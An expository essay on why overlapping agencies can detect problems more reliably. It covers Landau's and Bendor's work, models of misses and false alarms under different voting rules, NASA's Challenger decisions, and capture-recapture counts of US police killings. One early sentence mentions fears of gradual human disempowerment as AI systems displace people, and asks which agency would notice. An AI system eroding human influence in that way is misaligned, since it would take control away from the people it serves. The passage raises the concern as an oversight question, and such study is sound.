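# Redundancy and overlap among agencies as a source of reliable detection

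## Why governments might want more than one agency on the same task

In public administration, redundancy means having more agencies on a task than would be needed if none ever failed. Two transit authorities that carry commuters across the same bay are redundant in this sense, as are two inspectorates that visit the same factories. Governments have a great deal of redundancy, most of it unplanned, and reformers have generally tried to remove it. Since 1969, a small group of political scientists and economists has argued for keeping some of it because agencies fail, and a second agency may do what the first did not.

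The argument applies particularly to monitors, which are bodies whose task is to notice and report problems, such as inspectorates, statistical offices and outside evaluators. If a monitor misses a problem, there may be nobody else in a position to find out, whereas every passenger knows when buses stop running. The question has recently come up about artificial intelligence too, because some researchers fear gradual disempowerment, a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI systems replace human participation, and it is unclear which existing agency would notice.

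Duplication here means that two agencies do the same task in the same jurisdiction. Overlap means that two agencies have different main tasks but their jurisdictions partly coincide. For example, a tax office and a labor inspectorate may both examine the same company's payroll.

### The case against duplication

The usual view is that assigning a second agency to the same job is wasteful. The legal scholar Michael Doran, in *Legislative Organization and Administrative Redundancy* (2011), calls this the dominant position among academics. Milton Friedman, for example, wanted to replace overlapping anti-poverty programs with cash grants to the poor, which he thought would cost less and work better. Tax scholars have long debated whether Congress should subsidize an activity through spending or through a tax break, mostly assuming that it should not do both. Agencies with the same goal also have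 to coordinate, which is expensive and, if done badly, can undermine the goal.

Efficiency drives in Washington are based on the same idea. In 1995 William Roth, who chaired the Senate's Governmental Affairs Committee, complained that duplication and overlap were still "rampant" after several rounds of streamlining. When President Donald Trump signed an order in 2017 to reorganize the executive branch, he said there was "duplication and redundancy everywhere," according to the White House transcript. A year later the White House (2018) listed a single agency for food safety among its main proposals. Food safety is largely monitoring work, and more than a dozen federal agencies shared it when Doran wrote. After a merger, there would be no second federal inspector to catch a contaminated product that the single agency missed.

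The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit office of Congress, runs the most systematic search for duplication. A 2010 law requires it to look every year for programs and agencies with duplicative goals and to recommend what to consolidate or eliminate. In its first report under that law, in 2011, GAO counted more than a hundred programs for surface transportation, 82 for teacher quality and 47 for job training. By its *2026 Annual Report* (2026), GAO had made 2,148 proposals. Congress and the agencies had at least partly acted on 77 percent of them, which GAO estimates produced about $774.3 billion in financial benefits.

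That figure is a rough estimate, by GAO's own account, and it includes savings and extra revenue unrelated to duplication, so it does not measure the cost of duplication alone. Of the 38 new topics in 2026, 21 concern such savings or revenue, and the most valuable of the open items that GAO gives as examples would change what Medicare pays hospital outpatient departments. GAO also concedes that several agencies may properly work on one problem when it is large or complex, and it often objects only to how they do so. Thirteen agencies, including the FBI and the Federal Trade Commission, work against consumer scams, and GAO criticized them for having no common strategy and for not collaborating on figures for how widespread scams are. One can accept all of that criticism and still want thirteen agencies, or at least more than one, watching for scams.

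### Landau's airliner

Martin Landau, a political scientist then at the City University of New York, published the classic reply, "Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap," in 1969. He began with a recent flight on which he had sat through an emergency landing after something went wrong with the rudder. The pilot told him afterwards that the situation had been less ominous than it seemed, because he had been able to compensate with other features of the aircraft. Landau concluded that an airliner is "a very redundant system," and that this makes it both reliable and adaptable. The pilot relied on parts with other jobs that could do some of the rudder's work, rather than on a spare rudder, which is closer to overlap than to duplication.

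John von Neumann proved in the 1950s that one can build a machine of almost any desired reliability out of unreliable parts, provided there are enough of them and each errs rarely enough. His method was to run copies of the same computation side by side and go with the majority. Landau's summary was that arithmetic increases in redundancy yield geometric increases in reliability, so the cost may be quite manageable. Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?*, a blog post on weapons procurement, reproduces that summary at some length.

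In the same post's example, a process with 100 steps, each 99 percent reliable and all necessary, succeeds only 36.6 percent of the time. Adding a spare to every step doubles the number of parts. If the spare takes over when the first part fails, and one part's failure does not make the other's more likely, each step fails once in ten thousand times and the whole process succeeds about 99 percent of the time. This assumption of independent failure may hold for components on a workbench, but it may well not hold for agencies that share a budget, a minister and a set of data.

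Landau thought administrative doctrine idealized an organization whose units fit together so precisely that they were perfectly reliable, which would make any spare unit a waste. *The arrogance of optimism* (Landau and Chisholm, 1988) describes what happens when the units are imperfect. An organization that runs on the minimum of people, machines and units becomes "error-intolerant," because the failure of one part can endanger the rest. Landau and Chisholm give the example of Chrysler, which installed an assembly line that did away with parts inventories. A strike soon idled 21,000 workers at plants that were not on strike.

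For monitoring, a more important weakness of the minimal organization is that it has trouble discovering its own mistakes, because it has only one report and nothing to compare it with. According to Landau and Chisholm, President Franklin Roosevelt understood this and deliberately kept jurisdictions overlapping, encouraged agencies to compete, and used one source of information to challenge another. They contrast this with an episode from the Vietnam War. When the *New York Times* reported that Buddhists had taken over the radio station in Hue, Secretary of State Dean Rusk called the American consul there, who denied it. Rusk denounced the newspaper that evening. The report was true, and the consul later explained that he could tell from Rusk's request which answer Rusk wanted. But Rusk did have two sources and believed the one he preferred, so he might also have dismissed a third that supported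 the *Times*.

The claim that an organization without redundancy cannot detect its own errors is too strong if taken literally. An agency can recount its own figures, or ask someone to look for flaws in its plans before it acts on them. Landau and Chisholm recommend the latter, which engineers call fault analysis. But a recount is itself a form of redundancy, so an agency that does one already has some. The remaining dispute is over who should do the checking. Landau and Chisholm wanted independent experts outside the line of command to do it, as at NASA in the 1960s, where a separate top-level unit reviewed every critical decision, including launches.

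Their evidence is a series of episodes chosen to make a point, and the largest, the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, doesn't fit that point well. They blame NASA's turn to efficiency, which ended parallel testing and analysis. But engineers at the contractor had detected the danger in the rocket seals and asked for a delay, and their warning never reached the official who made the final decision.

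### Rival agencies in practice

Landau had argued mostly by analogy. The political scientist Jonathan Bendor applied the idea to real agencies in his book *Parallel Systems* (1985), and he distinguished two arguments that defenders of redundancy tend to conflate. Landau's argument is about breakdown, while the other comes from the economist William Niskanen, who analyzed the public agency as a monopolist in *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971). The legislature buys a service from a single bureau. The bureau knows what the service costs and the legislature does not, so a bureau chief who wants a larger budget can use that knowledge to get one. A rival bureau gives the legislature a second price to compare and another place to buy the service.

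Landau's argument concerns breakdowns and Niskanen's concerns greed, and neither depends on the other problem being present. The favorite example at the blog Acquisition Talk, the rocket company SpaceX, fits Niskanen's argument. The Defense Department was paying over $400 million for an average launch, and according to the blogger, nobody would have known that a launch to low orbit could cost less than $100 million if SpaceX had not built its own rocket.

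Both arguments apply to the missile race of the 1950s, when the Army developed a medium-range missile, Jupiter, and the Air Force developed a very similar one, Thor. Blanken and Lepore (2012), in *Unpacking the various meanings of redundancy*, cite the pair as a plain case of waste, in which each service wanted to grow and knew more about its own program than its political superiors did. Bendor viewed the rivalry more favorably. The government had to pay for a second program, but it got two attempts at a hard problem, by teams with good reason to find fault with each other. For instance, the Army's engineers protected their warhead with a nose cone whose surface burned away slowly on re-entry. The Air Force began with a heavy metal heat sink and later switched to the Army's method.

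These two readings are compatible, because Blanken and Lepore explain why the second program existed, while Bendor asked what benefit it brought. Bad motives can lead to useful duplication, but not reliably where it is needed. Doran observes something similar in Congress, where committees with overlapping jurisdictions each protect their own programs and create redundancy by accident. The fact that several agencies already share a task is therefore poor evidence that it needs more than one.

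Bendor's studies of city transit, reported earlier in *Redundancy in Public Transit* (1980), come closer to a test. One examines rival planning bodies in Minneapolis–St. Paul, and two examine daily operations, which bear more directly on reliability. In the San Francisco Bay Area, a bus agency and a separate rail district served overlapping routes. The bus agency had two long strikes, and the rail district had mechanical trouble and labor disputes of its own. But the organizations were almost completely independent, so a failure in one did not impair the other, and the combined system was more reliable than either part.

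Washington, D.C., ran its buses and trains as a monopoly, yet the system was more reliable than Bendor had expected from the theory. He attributed this largely to conservative technical design, though he also found that managers gave the old, ailing bus system too little attention. The comparison shows that a careful monopoly can be dependable, but not how much the number of agencies contributed, because it covers only one city of each kind and their equipment differed.

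The Loma Prieta earthquake of 1989 closed the Bay Bridge and several freeways in the San Francisco Bay Area, but most commuters still got to work by other bridges, ferry, or the rail tunnel under the bay. Santa Cruz, behind mountains with one major road across them, was nearly isolated. Access Magazine's *Redundancy* attributes much of the difference to the Bay Area's parallel routes, while acknowledging that Santa Cruz was closer to the epicenter and that nobody had planned those routes as backups.

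### Why detection is a special case

Inspectorates differ greatly from commuter trains and missiles, and "redundancy" covers several arrangements that work differently. Allan Lerner made this second point in the title of a 1986 article, "There Is More Than One Way to Be Redundant." Nowell, Bodkin and Bayoumi (2017), in *Redundancy in Disaster Response Systems*, studied the response to three large wildfires and found four kinds of redundancy: backup, cross-functionality, duplication and cross-checking. Each had its own benefits, and its own risks if managers neglected them.

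The differences matter a lot when the task is monitoring. An ordinary backup stands idle until the main unit fails. That works for a generator, because everyone notices a power cut, but a monitor's miss goes unnoticed, so nobody knows to call in the backup. Cross-functional staff can do each other's jobs, which keeps an office running when people are away but does not provide a second check. Duplicate monitors both watch the same things all the time. A cross-checker reviews the other monitor's work. An auditor who reads an inspector's files can catch a mistake in them, but will probably never learn of a factory the inspector failed to visit. Overlapping monitors watch some of the same things for different reasons and with different methods, so they may be less likely to share a blind spot, but they help only where their jurisdictions overlap.

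Blanken and Lepore sort redundancy differently, by whether the person in charge can use everything the units produce or only the single best result.

| | Only the best result counts | All results add up |
|---|---|---|
| Identical units | "True redundancy": parallel lines in a military communications network | "Expanded capacity": more armored divisions of the same kind |
| Different units | "Mission overlap": nuclear bombers, submarines and land-based missiles | "Portfolio diversification": fighter aircraft and anti-aircraft guns defending the same cities |

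Delivering a service belongs mostly in the right-hand column. After the earthquake, the rail tunnel was a good substitute for the bridge because it had a lot of unused capacity. A tunnel already full of trains would not have helped, however reliable it was. Detection belongs in the left-hand column. Once one inspector has found the contaminated batch, a second report adds confidence but finds nothing new. A small agency can therefore make up for a large one's miss, and adding a second agency can greatly improve detection. If two monitors each miss one problem in ten, and their misses are independent, both will miss only one in a hundred.

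This holds only if the people who receive the reports will act on a single warning. Von Neumann's machines followed the majority, a rule that would discard a correct warning from only one monitor. Acting on any warning avoids that problem but means acting on every false alarm, including those from the monitor most prone to them. The one-in-a-hundred figure also assumes that each monitor looks as hard as it would alone, which Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studies the safety of nuclear weapons, has given reasons to doubt.

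## How adding monitors changes missed cases and false alarms

Suppose a tax office, a labor inspectorate and a pension fund all examine the payrolls of the same 10,000 companies, 100 of which are hiding wages. Each agency catches 60 percent of the companies hiding wages and wrongly accuses 5 percent of the honest ones. We can use these invented figures to work out what a second and a third agency would add, and how much of that depends on what officials do when the agencies disagree.

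### The chance that every agency misses

A cheating company escapes only if all three agencies miss it. The tax office misses 40 of the 100 cheats. If the labor inspectorate misses 40 percent of those, 16 remain, and if the pension fund misses 40 percent of the 16, about six remain. The chance that at least one agency notices a given cheat is therefore 93.6 percent. For n monitors with detection probabilities d₁ to dₙ, the general formula is:

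1 − (1 − d₁) × (1 − d₂) × … × (1 − dₙ)

Engineers use the same formula for parts connected in parallel, where the system works as long as one part does.

The monitors need not be equally good. A new monitor that catches 20 percent of problems will catch 20 percent of whatever the others missed, so adding it to an agency that catches 80 percent raises detection to 84 percent. Returns diminish because fewer missed problems remain for each new monitor to catch. In the payroll example, the second agency adds 24 percentage points, the third adds 9.6, and a fourth would add less than four.

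Blanken and Lepore use this to test whether a second unit is worth its cost. It is if (1 − p)pV is greater than C, where p is the probability that each unit succeeds, V is the value of success and C is the cost of a unit. With the payroll figures, a second agency is worth having if it costs less than 24 percent of the value of catching every cheat. For a third agency, the limit is 9.6 percent.

All of this assumes independence, a demanding condition under which the labor inspectorate catches 60 percent of the cheats that the tax office missed, just as it catches 60 percent of cheats in general. But the companies that got past the tax office are presumably better hidden, so the inspectorate may well catch a smaller share of them. Blanken and Lepore also consider a better case than independence, in which the second unit never fails when the first one does, so at least one always succeeds. The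 second agency would then add 40 points instead of 24. Their military examples suggest looking for units that fail under different conditions. Winter weather can ground aircraft while tanks keep moving, and the spring thaw can leave the tanks stuck in mud when the aircraft are flying again.

The formula also assumes that every agency examines every company and that no agency works less hard because others are looking too. Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, notes that earlier work on redundancy took the agencies' behavior as given in this way.

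### Counting false alarms

Landau's argument was about parts that fail to do their job. Heimann (1993), in *Understanding the Challenger Disaster*, took it as a starting point for a broader theory of reliability that includes both of the errors statisticians call type I and type II. For a monitor, these are the miss and the false alarm. (Authors differ on which is which, so the plain names are safer.)

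False alarms add up in the same way as detections. An honest company avoids accusation only if all three agencies clear it, and the chance of that is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or 85.7 percent. The other 14.3 percent face at least one accusation. With 9,900 honest companies and 100 cheats, the agencies together make about 1,412 false accusations and 94 correct ones. Only 6 percent of the accused companies are cheating, compared with 11 percent if the tax office worked alone.

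Officials could instead wait until two agencies agree, or all three. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, give one formula that covers all these rules. They study organizations that accept or reject projects, but one can read "accept" as "raise the alarm." If each of n members says yes with probability p, the chance that at least k of them say yes is the sum, for every j from k to n, of

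C(n, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick j members out of n. For two out of three agencies and a real cheat, this is 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 + 0.6³, or 64.8 percent. The false-alarm rate comes from the same sum with p = 0.05, which assumes that the agencies' false alarms are independent as well as their misses.

| Rule | Detection probability | False-alarm rate | Cheats flagged (of 100) | Honest companies flagged (of 9,900) | Share of alarms that are true |
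|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agency alone | 60% | 5% | 60 | 495 | 11% |
| Any one of three | 93.6% | 14.3% | 94 | 1,412 | 6% |
| Two of three | 64.8% | 0.7% | 65 | 72 | 47% |
| All three | 21.6% | 0.01% | 22 | 1 | 95% |

A government that adds two agencies and requires all three to agree will miss 78 cheats out of 100, many more than the tax office alone would miss. Majority rule produces fewer false alarms than one agency and only slightly fewer missed cases.

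Engineers get excellent results from von Neumann's method of majority voting, because they start with good parts. Saltzer and Kaashoek (2009), in *Principles of Computer System Design*, calculate that if each of three copies of a component works with probability R, the trio works with probability 3R² − 2R³, again assuming independence. Copies that are 99.9 percent reliable make a trio that is 99.9997 percent reliable. Copies that are 60 percent reliable gain only five points, and below 50 percent voting makes the trio less reliable than a single copy. Three agencies that each catch 40 percent of cheats would catch only 35 percent by majority vote. Inspectors looking for something that people are trying to hide may well be in that range.

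Saltzer and Kaashoek also warn that if two copies go wrong in the same way, the system accepts their answer and flags the working copy for repair. An agency that is alone in reporting a real problem could likewise be treated as the faulty one.

Some of the any-one rule's gain comes merely from accusing more companies, which the tax office could do alone by acting on weaker evidence. Suppose the strength of evidence against companies follows a bell curve, with the same spread for honest companies and cheats. If the tax office lowered its standard until it accused 14.3 percent of honest companies, it would catch about 80 percent of cheats. So of the 34 percentage points that the any-one rule adds, about 20 come from the looser standard and 14 from having two more agencies look. Majority rule looks better in this kind of comparison than it does in the table. If the tax office alone accused only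 0.7 percent of honest companies, as majority rule does, it would catch about 29 percent of cheats, less than half the share that majority rule catches.

Officials don't have to commit to one rule, because the number of agencies that accuse a company indicates how likely it is to be cheating. A company accused by exactly one agency has a 2 percent chance of being a cheat. The chance is 38 percent with exactly two accusers and 95 percent with three. Officials could reasonably respond to one accusation with a phone call and to two with an audit.

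These percentages fall quickly when the problem is rarer. If one company in 1,000 were cheating, fewer than 1 percent of alarms would be true under the any-one rule and about 8 percent under majority rule, even with agencies as competent as before.

### Approvals and warnings at NASA

Heimann applied his theory to NASA before and after the loss of the shuttle *Challenger*. A launch decision carries the same two risks as a payroll inspection. Managers can launch an unsafe shuttle or hold back a safe one.

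Adding redundant offices at NASA could make launch decisions more cautious or less, depending on what the new offices have the power to do. If every office must approve a launch, any one of them can stop it. This is the any-one rule for warnings, and it makes dangerous launches rare but needless delays common. If one office's approval is enough, a launch stops only when all the offices object, so adding offices makes a dangerous launch more likely.

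NASA formally had the cautious arrangement, in which each flight needed approval at successively higher levels of management. But each level considered fewer issues than the one below, and managers did not have to report a problem they had already accepted unless something about it had changed. In 1984 officials at the highest level learned about erosion of the rocket seals and treated it as an acceptable risk. After that, a new worry about the seals would reach them only if managers at every level in between chose to pass it on.

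In effect, NASA required unanimity for warnings as well as for approvals. If three levels each pass on 60 percent of the sound warnings they receive, the official at the top hears 21.6 percent of them (the bottom row of the table). When the contractor's engineers asked for a delay in 1986, their request stopped partway up. Another level of review would have added one more place for the request to stop, unless the reviewers there had direct access to the engineers.

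NASA's superiors also wanted both errors to be rare, but any given rule reduces one while increasing the other. In a 1997 book, Heimann compares NASA with the Food and Drug Administration. Politicians tell both agencies not to hold up valuable technology, but they also expect no major accidents. The book's cases include new AIDS drugs, where either a needless delay or a harmful drug can kill people.

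### Choosing a rule

How many agencies should have to agree depends on how much harm each kind of error does. In the payroll example, moving from majority rule to the any-one rule catches about 29 more cheats and sends investigators to about another 1,340 honest companies. The move is worthwhile if catching a cheat does more than 47 times as much good as a needless investigation does harm. Majority rule is the best of the three when that ratio is between about 1.6 and 47, and unanimity makes sense only below about 1.6. For a wage fraud, the ratio might be anywhere in this range. For a fault that could destroy a shuttle, it is probably far above 47, which is a good reason to let any one engineer stop a launch.

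Sah and Stiglitz derive a more general result. The best rule requires approval from less than a majority if the total expected loss from accepting every bad project is smaller than the total expected gain from accepting every good one, and if members are more prone to reject good projects than to accept bad ones. The payroll agencies meet the condition about errors, since they miss 40 percent of cheats and wrongly accuse only 5 percent of honest companies. Because honest companies are 99 times as common as cheats, the agencies meet the condition about losses and gains only if catching a cheat is worth more than 99 needless investigations. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so the any-one rule can be best at a lower value, as the figure of 47 shows.

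Examining cases also costs money, and the amount depends heavily on the order in which agencies look. Sah and Stiglitz distinguish three kinds of organization. In a committee, every member examines every project. In a hierarchy, a project goes to the next level only if the level below approved it, and the organization accepts it only if the top level does. In a polyarchy, the organization accepts a project as soon as any one member approves it. A hierarchy therefore makes the same decisions as a unanimous committee, and a polyarchy makes the same decisions as a committee that needs only one vote, but both take less work than the equivalent committee.

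With the payroll figures, a hierarchy saves far more examinations than a polyarchy. A committee of three agencies conducts 30,000 examinations. In a hierarchy, the labor inspectorate would examine only the 555 companies that the tax office had flagged, and the pension fund only the 61 or so that both had flagged, for a total of about 10,600. A polyarchy would still need about 28,400, because most companies are honest and every agency has to examine nearly all of them to confirm that no agency objects. When problems are rare, reviewing another agency's alarms takes few examinations, while searching again for missed cases takes almost as many as the original search. A government that wants to save money will therefore be tempted to have its second monitor review alarms, which can reduce false accusations but cannot find additional cheats.

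More monitors make it possible to reduce both missed cases and false alarms. Sah and Stiglitz find that a larger committee should require more votes, though the number required should rise more slowly than the membership. Five payroll agencies that accuse a company when any two agree would catch 91 percent of cheats and falsely accuse 2.3 percent of honest companies. Compared with three agencies under the any-one rule, the detection rate would be about two percentage points lower, but there would be over four-fifths fewer false alarms.

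Sah (1991) cites the Moore–Shannon theorem, under which a system built from unreliable components can be completely reliable if it has enough of them and each has some ability to do its job. He adds that the theorem requires an infinite number of components, which to an economist means an infinite cost.

Adding monitors is also a poor remedy for decline over time. Saltzer and Kaashoek imagine an airplane that has three engines and needs two of them, where each engine runs for 6,000 hours on average before it fails. If failures are independent and an old engine is no more likely to fail than a new one, the plane can fly for an average of only 5,000 hours, less than a plane with one engine. The extra engines help a lot on a six-hour flight but make failure more likely over thousands of hours without repairs. Similarly, if each payroll agency stays competent for 12 years on average and nobody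 restores it afterwards, a majority of the three will last for an average of 10 years, and at least one will last for an average of 22. Governments expect their inspectorates to last longer than that, so somebody has to notice when one has stopped working, and redundancy makes this harder to see. If the pension fund keeps catching the cheats, no scandal will reveal that the tax office has stopped catching them. For machines, Saltzer and Kaashoek advise recording every failure that another part has covered for. Agencies could do something similar by comparing their lists of cases.

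### One large agency or several small ones

So far, each added agency has had its own budget, and a critic of duplication could fairly object that any monitor does better with three times the money. Blanken and Lepore accept this framing. They treat the military budget as fixed and ask which structure gets the most out of it.

The effect of adding monitors depends on how detection responds to effort. A simple assumption is that monitors find the same share of the remaining problems in each hour of work, so they find fewer as they continue. The detection probability is then 1 − e^(−effort), where e is about 2.718. Monitors find 63 percent of problems with one unit of effort, 86 percent with two and 95 percent with three.

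On this assumption, dividing the work among agencies doesn't change the miss rate. Three agencies with one unit each will all miss a problem with probability e⁻¹ × e⁻¹ × e⁻¹, or e⁻³, which is also the miss rate of one agency with three units. If the tax office had the budgets of all three payroll agencies, it would catch 93.6 percent of cheats by itself. The geometric gain in reliability that Landau admired would then come from the amount of searching rather than the number of agencies.

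But no agency could probably find everything, however long it looked. A tax office might have no legal right to interview workers, or might never think of unpaid overtime as a tax matter. Suppose that each agency has a blind spot covering 20 percent of problems, that the blind spots are independent, and that three units of effort are available. One agency using all three detects 0.8 × (1 − e⁻³), or 76 percent. Two agencies with one and a half units each detect 62 percent separately and about 86 percent together. A single agency could not match that with any amount of effort, because its blind spot limits it to 80 percent.

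Fixed costs weaken the case for splitting. Every agency needs a director, offices, lawyers and a computer system before it can examine anything, and a government with two agencies pays for them twice. The next table shows the detection probability when each agency must first spend part of the three units on these costs.

| Overheads per agency | One agency | Two agencies | Three agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
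| None | 76.0% | 85.7% | 87.9% |
| 0.25 units | 74.9% | 81.6% | 80.7% |
| 0.5 units | 73.4% | 75.6% | 67.8% |

Two agencies remain better than one until each agency's overheads consume about a fifth of the total budget. A third agency is much harder to justify, because it adds only two points to detection when overheads are zero and makes detection worse once they are even moderately high.

These figures count only detections, under the any-one rule. If an agency's false-alarm rate stays at 5 percent whatever its budget, two agencies will falsely accuse nearly 10 percent of honest companies, so a government that is very worried about false accusations might still prefer one agency. The figures also depend on the agencies' blind spots being independent. If both agencies were blind to the same 20 percent of problems, two would detect 76 percent before overheads, the same as one agency.

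Splitting the budget thus helps because agencies differ in what they can see, and a government might get those differences without founding a second agency. It could set up two teams inside the tax office, one to analyze payroll records and one to interview workers, and pay for only one set of overheads. That would probably be the better choice if the teams stayed as different as two agencies would be, but they would share a director, who might decide that neither team should pursue unpaid overtime.

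## What a second monitor has been measured to find

The payroll figures were invented because real ones are scarce. To get real figures, two monitors must watch the same activity and keep separate records, and someone must match the records case by case. Researchers have done this for killings by US police. Federal inspectors do something similar for nursing homes by repeating inspections that a state has just done.

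### Two federal counts of killings by police

In 2003 the Bureau of Justice Statistics (BJS), the statistical agency of the US Justice Department, began counting everyone who died while police were arresting them. A coordinator in each state was supposed to find these deaths and report them to the Arrest-Related Deaths program, but eight jurisdictions, including Georgia and Maryland, had not taken part by 2009. The FBI, also part of the Justice Department, was already collecting homicide reports, which police departments submit voluntarily. These reports include killings by officers that the departments consider justified.

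BJS intended its program as a complete census but could not check this from the program's records, which covered only agencies that had reported a death. A police department that had killed nobody looked the same as one that had not replied. Banks, Couzens and Planty (2015), in *Assessment of Coverage in the Arrest-Related Deaths Program*, therefore compared the program's list with the FBI's for 2003 to 2009 and 2011. The BJS list had 3,620 killings by police and the FBI list had 3,385. Only 1,681 were on both, so the two lists together had 5,324. Adding either list to the other increases the number of known killings by roughly half.

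### Estimating what both lists missed

The comparison also allows an estimate of how many killings were on neither list. The method, capture-recapture, is best known from studies of wild animals. If a biologist tags and releases 100 fish in a lake, and 20 of the next 100 she catches have tags, then the tagged fish are probably about a fifth of all the fish in the lake, so the lake has about 500.

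For the police killings, the FBI list serves as the second catch. Of its 3,385 deaths, 1,681 were also on the BJS list, or 49.7 percent. If BJS found the same share of all killings, then its 3,620 deaths are 49.7 percent of the total, and the total is about 7,290. The general formula is:

total = (number on first list × number on second list) ÷ number on both lists

The published estimate is slightly higher, at 7,427, because the researchers divided the deaths into groups by age and race, estimated each group separately and added the results. By that estimate, BJS found 49 percent of the killings, the FBI found 46 percent, and 2,103 killings, or 28 percent, were on neither list.

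These percentages agree with the detection formula, by which two independent monitors that catch 49 and 46 percent of cases will together catch about 72 percent. The agreement is guaranteed because capture-recapture assumes independence to estimate the total, so it is not evidence that the lists were independent.

*Arrest-Related Deaths Program Assessment* (Banks, Couzens and colleagues, 2015) explains that the two lists were difficult to match because they had no names or identity numbers in common. The researchers considered only pairs of records with the same police agency, sex and year, and scored each pair on how closely the date, age and race agreed. They decided uncertain matches at random, with a probability based on the score, and repeated the procedure 1,000 times. The estimated coverage of the BJS program varied by less than two percentage points, but every repetition used the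 same scoring rules. The researchers treated matches as certain for only about 31 percent of the deaths on the BJS list. If those were the only real matches, the formula would give a total of nearly 11,000 deaths.

### Why the true number is probably higher

Even with perfect matching, the formula gives too low a total when both lists tend to include the same deaths. Suppose police kill 1,000 people, and half of the deaths are widely publicized and half are obscure. Each of two lists includes 80 percent of the publicized deaths and 20 percent of the obscure ones, or 500 deaths in all. They share 320 publicized deaths and 20 obscure ones, so the formula gives 500 × 500 ÷ 340, or about 735. The two lists together include 660 deaths, so an analyst would conclude that both lists missed about 75 deaths, when they actually missed 340.

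Calculating separately for publicized and obscure deaths would give the right answer, 500 in each group. The BJS researchers divided their deaths into groups for this reason. But age and race were the only reliable characteristics both lists recorded in enough detail, and neither measures publicity well.

Ball and Lum (2015), in *BJS Report on Arrest-Related Deaths*, argued that publicity probably affected both lists. They work at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, which estimates death tolls in armed conflicts. In 26 states, the BJS program found killings only through the news media, and a death that attracts reporters may also be more likely to reach the FBI. Some state coordinators also used the same reporting channels that supply the FBI, which has the same effect. Ball and Lum therefore regarded the 28 percent as a minimum.

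Lists can also overlap less than chance would predict, for example if one group documents victims from one political party and another group documents victims from its rival. The formula then overestimates the total. In *Estimating Undocumented Homicides with Two Lists and List Dependence*, Lum and Ball (2015) report that, in their experience, most lists overlap more than chance would predict.

An analyst cannot tell from two lists of deaths alone how dependent the lists are. They provide three counts (deaths on the first list only, on the second only, and on both), but the analyst has four things to estimate: the total number of deaths, the coverage of each of the two lists, and the dependence between them. A third list helps because it is another sample of the deaths. The analyst can count how many of its deaths are on both of the other lists, on one of them, or on neither, and so check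 whether those two overlap more than they would if they were independent. Three lists provide seven counts, just enough to estimate the total, three coverage rates, and the dependence within each of the three pairs. The analyst must still assume that the dependence between two lists is the same for deaths on the third list as for deaths not on it.

Lum and Ball had only two lists for the United States, so they borrowed the strength of dependence from Colombia, Guatemala, Kosovo, Sierra Leone and Syria, where their organization had between three and five lists of killings. One can express dependence as an odds ratio, θ, the factor by which being on one list multiplies a death's odds of being on the other. Then:

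number on neither list = θ × (number on first only × number on second only) ÷ number on both

If the US lists are independent (θ = 1), the estimate is 1,966 missing deaths, as before. Lum and Ball estimated about 10,000 killings in total, with roughly half on neither list, which corresponds to a θ of about 2.4.

Civil wars may be a reasonable guide to American police statistics because the strength of dependence was similar across the five countries, and because the Colombian data include one list from the police and another from news and non-governmental reports, much like the American pair. The figure of 10,000 is still rough, and it mostly shows how much the answer depends on an assumption that nobody can test with two lists.

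BJS also published an upper estimate of 9,937, which is very close to Lum and Ball's figure but has a different basis. The lower estimate assumes that police agencies absent from both lists killed nobody, while the upper one assumes that they killed as many people, on average, as the agencies that reported. The upper estimate is probably too high, since agencies on both lists averaged 5.2 killings and agencies on only one list averaged 1.5. The missing agencies are presumably more like the second group.

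### What news reports added

BJS began its assessment partly because its count of killings had jumped. The program had recorded an average of 406 a year through 2008. It then began searching the web for possible cases, and in 2011 it recorded 689, an estimated 69 percent of the total. A single agency made this gain by changing its method, although the new method in effect used journalists as another monitor.

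BJS suspended the program in 2014 and tested a new design the next year. *Arrest-Related Deaths Program Redesign Study, 2015–16* (Banks, Ruddle and colleagues, 2016) describes the new design. Software collected news articles that mentioned a death or a shooting near words such as "police" or "custody," removed duplicates and picked out the articles most likely to be relevant. In about a year it sorted more than two million articles, and staff read about 250,000 of them. The designers gave extra weight to deaths with little coverage when they trained the software, so that it would not find only famous cases. The search found only one article for 18 percent of the deaths. BJS then asked the police and the coroner or medical examiner to confirm each death and to report any others.

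For June to August 2015, the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Arrest-Related Deaths Program* (2019) counted 424 deaths of all kinds during arrests. A search of news coverage found 376 of them, and agencies reported the other 48. The report's table leaves out 25 deaths whose manner was undetermined or unknown.

| Manner of death | Total | Found by news search | Added by agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homicide | 268 | 267 | 1 |
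| Suicide | 75 | 62 | 13 |
| Accident | 50 | 27 | 23 |
| Natural causes | 6 | 1 | 5 |

Asking the agencies added few homicides to those BJS had already found in the news, but it nearly doubled the count of accidental deaths. Both methods probably missed some deaths, because BJS surveyed only a sample of the police agencies without a death in the news, and about a third of that sample did not reply.

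The agencies also denied 62 of the 388 deaths that the news search had suggested. Further checking showed that 56 of the 62 did belong in the count, so BJS would have lost them if it had treated any denial as final. The agencies submitted 131 deaths that the news search had apparently missed, but BJS rejected 83 of them, half because the person had died in a jail or prison.

A newer law lets the Justice Department cut a state's grants if the state fails to report deaths. Because BJS may use its data only for statistics and research, the department moved the job of collecting these reports to another bureau.

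The *Guardian* compiled its own list of law-enforcement-related deaths from news reports. Feldman, Gruskin and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying underreporting of law-enforcement-related deaths in United States vital statistics*, compared the newspaper's 2015 list with official statistics from death certificates. After they removed cases that did not fit the official definition, the newspaper's list had 1,086 deaths and the official statistics had 523, with 487 in both. Capture-recapture gives an estimated total of 1,166 deaths, including 44 that neither source recorded. By this estimate, the newspaper found 93 percent of the deaths and the government 45 percent.

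This total is much less sensitive to dependence than the one from the two federal lists. Feldman and colleagues recalculated it with the strongest dependence that Lum and Ball had reported, a θ of about 2.5, and it rose by only 67 deaths, to 1,233. The same θ would add about 3,000 to the federal estimate. The newspaper's list included nearly every death in the official statistics, so dependence would have to be much stronger than that to cause a large error. Dependence could be stronger in rural areas, where there are few local reporters.

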